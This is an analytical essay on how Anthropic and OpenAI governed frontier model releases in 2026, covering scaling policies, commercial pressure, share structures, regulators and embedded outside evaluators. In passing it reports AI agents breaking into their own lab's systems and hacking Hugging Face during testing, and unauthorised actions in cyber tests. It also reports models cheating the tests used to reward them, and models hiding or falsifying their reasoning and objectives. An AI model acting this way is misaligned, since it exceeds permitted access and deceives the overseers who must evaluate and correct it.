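The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

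Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Both conditions are hard to meet. For the second, if four competitors had such models and each had an independent 80% chance of having a convincing safety case, there would be only a 41% chance that all four had one.

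Before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

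| Policy | Usual rule | If a competitor is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Have the required safeguards before deploying a more dangerous model | May lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have sufficient safeguards before deploying a high-risk model | May adjust its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Follow its own safety plan and publish regular reports on risk | Makes no promise to delay |

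Anthropic's new policy is a bigger retreat than OpenAI's exception. OpenAI keeps its usual rule until a competitor releases something dangerous, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic can still choose to be stricter, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

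### Did Anthropic's bills cause the change?

Anthropic blamed competition. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this explanation leaves a lot out but is not wrong. He also reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

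The timing also fits a financial explanation. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in early 2026, when it was taking on far larger compute commitments that would have made a long pause much more expensive.

But Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently made the same argument, that no company could slow down alone, and his lab can rely on Alphabet's profits instead of repeatedly seeking outside investors. Competition is therefore enough to explain the change, although Anthropic's bills probably made it more willing to give up the promise.

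### Which lab slowed down in 2026

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, although it was losing far more money than Anthropic. If financial pressure mattered most, OpenAI should have been the less careful lab. It delayed a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities. Four days after Axios first covered the delay, Anthropic said in a 186-page risk report that its most capable models did not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards described in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the two labs had swapped their usual roles.

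OpenAI had new evidence to react to. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own systems during testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A source said the Hugging Face incident changed how the labs thought about safety.

New evidence does not fully explain why the labs reached different conclusions, because Anthropic also had worrying results. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two labs' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Pressure from preparing to sell shares to the public does not explain the difference either, because both labs were doing so. OpenAI may have been more alarmed because its own agents had attacked another company.

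The delay was also short. On 1 September, about three weeks after news of the delay broke, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly. By then the company had decided that the model did reach its "critical" threshold, so it planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up some revenue for safety, but probably not much.

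Anthropic has also turned down money. It withheld Mythos from the general public in April 2026, and in February it lost the Department of War as a customer over its limits on military use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports, so the department still got a frontier model. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left a lot of room for military use.

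A lab can benefit from a model in its own research without selling it, so it gives up less by withholding a release than it appears to. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company called it one of many experimental versions it never meant to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

### Doubts inside the labs

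On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described the debates to her. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the labs to stop training new models.

Her sources gave technical reasons. Labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the newest internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

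Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it might hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

The labs' findings about these models are enough to explain the employees' doubts, whoever the labs owe money to. The employees' fear about profits is a prediction, and neither lab had released the models in question when Mills wrote. But a lab that has spent heavily on a model it can't sell still has to pay its suppliers, so the pressure to release is likely to grow.

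According to Fortune (2026), Marks, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, said companies keep building models they consider dangerous because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees were more worried. Commercial pressure and fear of competitors are hard to separate in practice, because losing to a competitor does more damage to a lab with large bills to pay.

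### Why customers may not reward care

The argument for customers as a safeguard is that businesses do not want a model that leaks their data or damages their systems, so a careless lab should lose sales. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman explained when this kind of pressure works. Customers who think a product is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit requires an alternative, and voice works best when the company believes that customers who complain might leave.

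Both also require customers to notice the problem. A business can easily tell when a model refuses a harmless request, but it has almost no way to tell whether the lab tested the model thoroughly. Customers may therefore complain about excessive caution more often than about inadequate testing. Axios reports that Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September 2026 after complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests isn't necessarily less safe, but on refusals, customers were pushing Anthropic only toward less caution.

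A lab's financial incentive to finish its tests depends on how many customers would learn the cause of an accident and be able to leave. As a rough example, suppose cutting its tests short would earn a lab an extra $1 billion but add a 1% chance of an accident. If every customer understood the cause and could leave, the accident would cost the lab $200 billion of business. The expected loss would be $2 billion, so the lab should finish the tests. But if only half the customers learned the cause and only half of those could switch, the expected loss would be $500 million, and the lab could expect to profit by releasing early.

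Hirschman found that when lorries began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the most demanding customers switched to lorries, and the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The railways did not improve, partly because public money covered their losses. Investors' money can similarly protect a lab from lost sales, so a lab that can raise another $40 billion has less reason to listen to its customers than one that depends on their payments.

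The same thing can happen with staff. A worried researcher who resigns may attract public attention but leaves the lab with one fewer internal critic. Contracts can also prevent employees from speaking up. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic put hidden clauses in severance agreements to stop former staff from criticising it, and backed down only after OpenAI was criticised for doing the same. Anthropic's scaling policy now rules out agreements that stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, and lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously.

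Investors have more information than customers and more to lose. Amazon's warning to the government about Fable 5 is the best example of a backer acting on a safety problem despite some harm to its own interests, though its stake in Anthropic was not its only reason for giving it.

Investors also have a weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe than an ordinary accident, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $15 billion. If the risky decision earned $20 billion, shareholders would still expect to gain from it, and other people would bear most of the expected damage.

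Insurance could narrow that gap, since an insurer would charge a reckless lab more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It said its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also warned that as its models get better at hiding their objectives, it may become less able to measure whether they are aligned.

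Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger by mentioning the risk of extinction only briefly and making Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also finds little sign that the company would slow down alone. Anthropic supports an industry-wide effort to control the pace of development, but apart from accepting outside evaluators, it wants other labs to act too. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus says that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI.

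A prospectus may not reflect a company's real views. Lawyers list serious risks so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, while the company wants those same shareholders to buy. The statement about losing to competitors is harder to dismiss as legal caution, because it describes Anthropic's business plan.

Despite the warnings, Anthropic's shares jumped when trading began, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may have thought the risks were small or already known about them. A less comforting explanation is that the risk of extinction gives an individual investor little reason to pay less, because they face the same chance of a global catastrophe whether or not they buy the shares.

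### Can a government still stop a lab?

Governments can act quickly against a lab with many important customers. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's two newest models offline within hours, even though some of the world's largest companies owned shares in the lab or sold its products.

The order was an easy test, however, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers had come to rely on it. No government has yet tried to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on. The Department of War's slow break with Anthropic came closer, but even then the National Security Agency kept using Mythos.

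Anthropic has also been able to challenge the government in court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the "supply chain risk" label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan.

Investors and executives objected to how the government controlled releases in June, but many of those quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clearer rules, not an end to government involvement. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Predictable rules could make it easier for a regulator to act, because customers and investors could prepare.

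A lab that the armed forces and major companies rely on may be hard to close, but a government also has more reason to want to run it. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that the dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan includes possible nationalisation among the company's political risks.

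There is little evidence so far that commercial dependence on a lab has protected it from regulators. Such protection is more likely once a model has been on sale for a long time, which is a good reason to examine models before release, when nobody yet depends on them.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to keep decisions about safety away from people whose main interest is profit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares:

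| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
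| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust can replace most of the directors, and the founders choose the rest. The directors can replace the chief executive. Amazon and Google cannot choose directors or replace the chief executive. Critics once worried that large shareholders might jointly rewrite the trust's rules, but non-voting shares make that much harder.

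The founders are a bigger check on the trust than outside investors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. Their control ends once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to their company for 90 days, but the trust's power has no end date.

The founders also have a lot to gain from a high share price. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would still leave about $4 billion. They could give away more without losing their say over the controlling share.

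Under the February 2026 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, approve the risk report and any resulting release plans, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust do not normally decide whether to release a model. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other labs' models are dangerous anyway. This is a sensible safeguard, because a lab under commercial pressure would find that argument the easiest to misuse.

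In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses. In July, however, the company stopped promising all regular staff access to the complete reports and instead guaranteed it to at least 200 employees, saying some of the information was too sensitive to share widely.

The trust's four current members are a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members could probably recognise a badly run company, but they would need expert advice to challenge Anthropic's technical judgements.

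### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company that runs the business. In October 2025, OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California because it needed them not to oppose its restructuring. Under these promises, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

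OpenAI's arrangement is formally stronger than Anthropic's, because the committee can block a particular model. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when OpenAI made these promises, so they would often be supervising themselves.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release that executives want? | The board, and also the trust if the case rests on other labs' risks | The foundation's safety committee |
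| Who can replace the directors? | The trust for most seats and the founders for the rest | The foundation |
| Who can check the body at the top? | The founders and employees together | The two attorneys general, if OpenAI breaks its promises |
| Can cloud companies outvote it? | No, their shares carry no vote | No, the foundation appoints the directors |

The attorneys general are the only people in the table with no financial or professional tie to either lab. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks a promise, but they would need to find out about the breach, and going to court could then take months.

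Neither lab's rules remove the informal power of its staff and suppliers, which OpenAI's directors ran into in November 2023.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators address a different weakness: customers, investors and regulators can't see how safe a model is. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups also publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

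The evaluators can't stop either lab from releasing a model, but they can make a bad decision harder to hide. In November, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated how quickly the company's AI research was speeding up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version of METR's assessment, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

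The race model partly supports that decision, since the danger usually rises when teams learn how capable their competitors are. But the model doesn't cover information about safety, which could make a race less dangerous. Anthropic's own policy depends on such information, because the company promises to match its competitors' protections only when it has strong evidence of what they are. Evaluators who work at both labs, as METR does, are best placed to provide that evidence, if the labs let them publish it.
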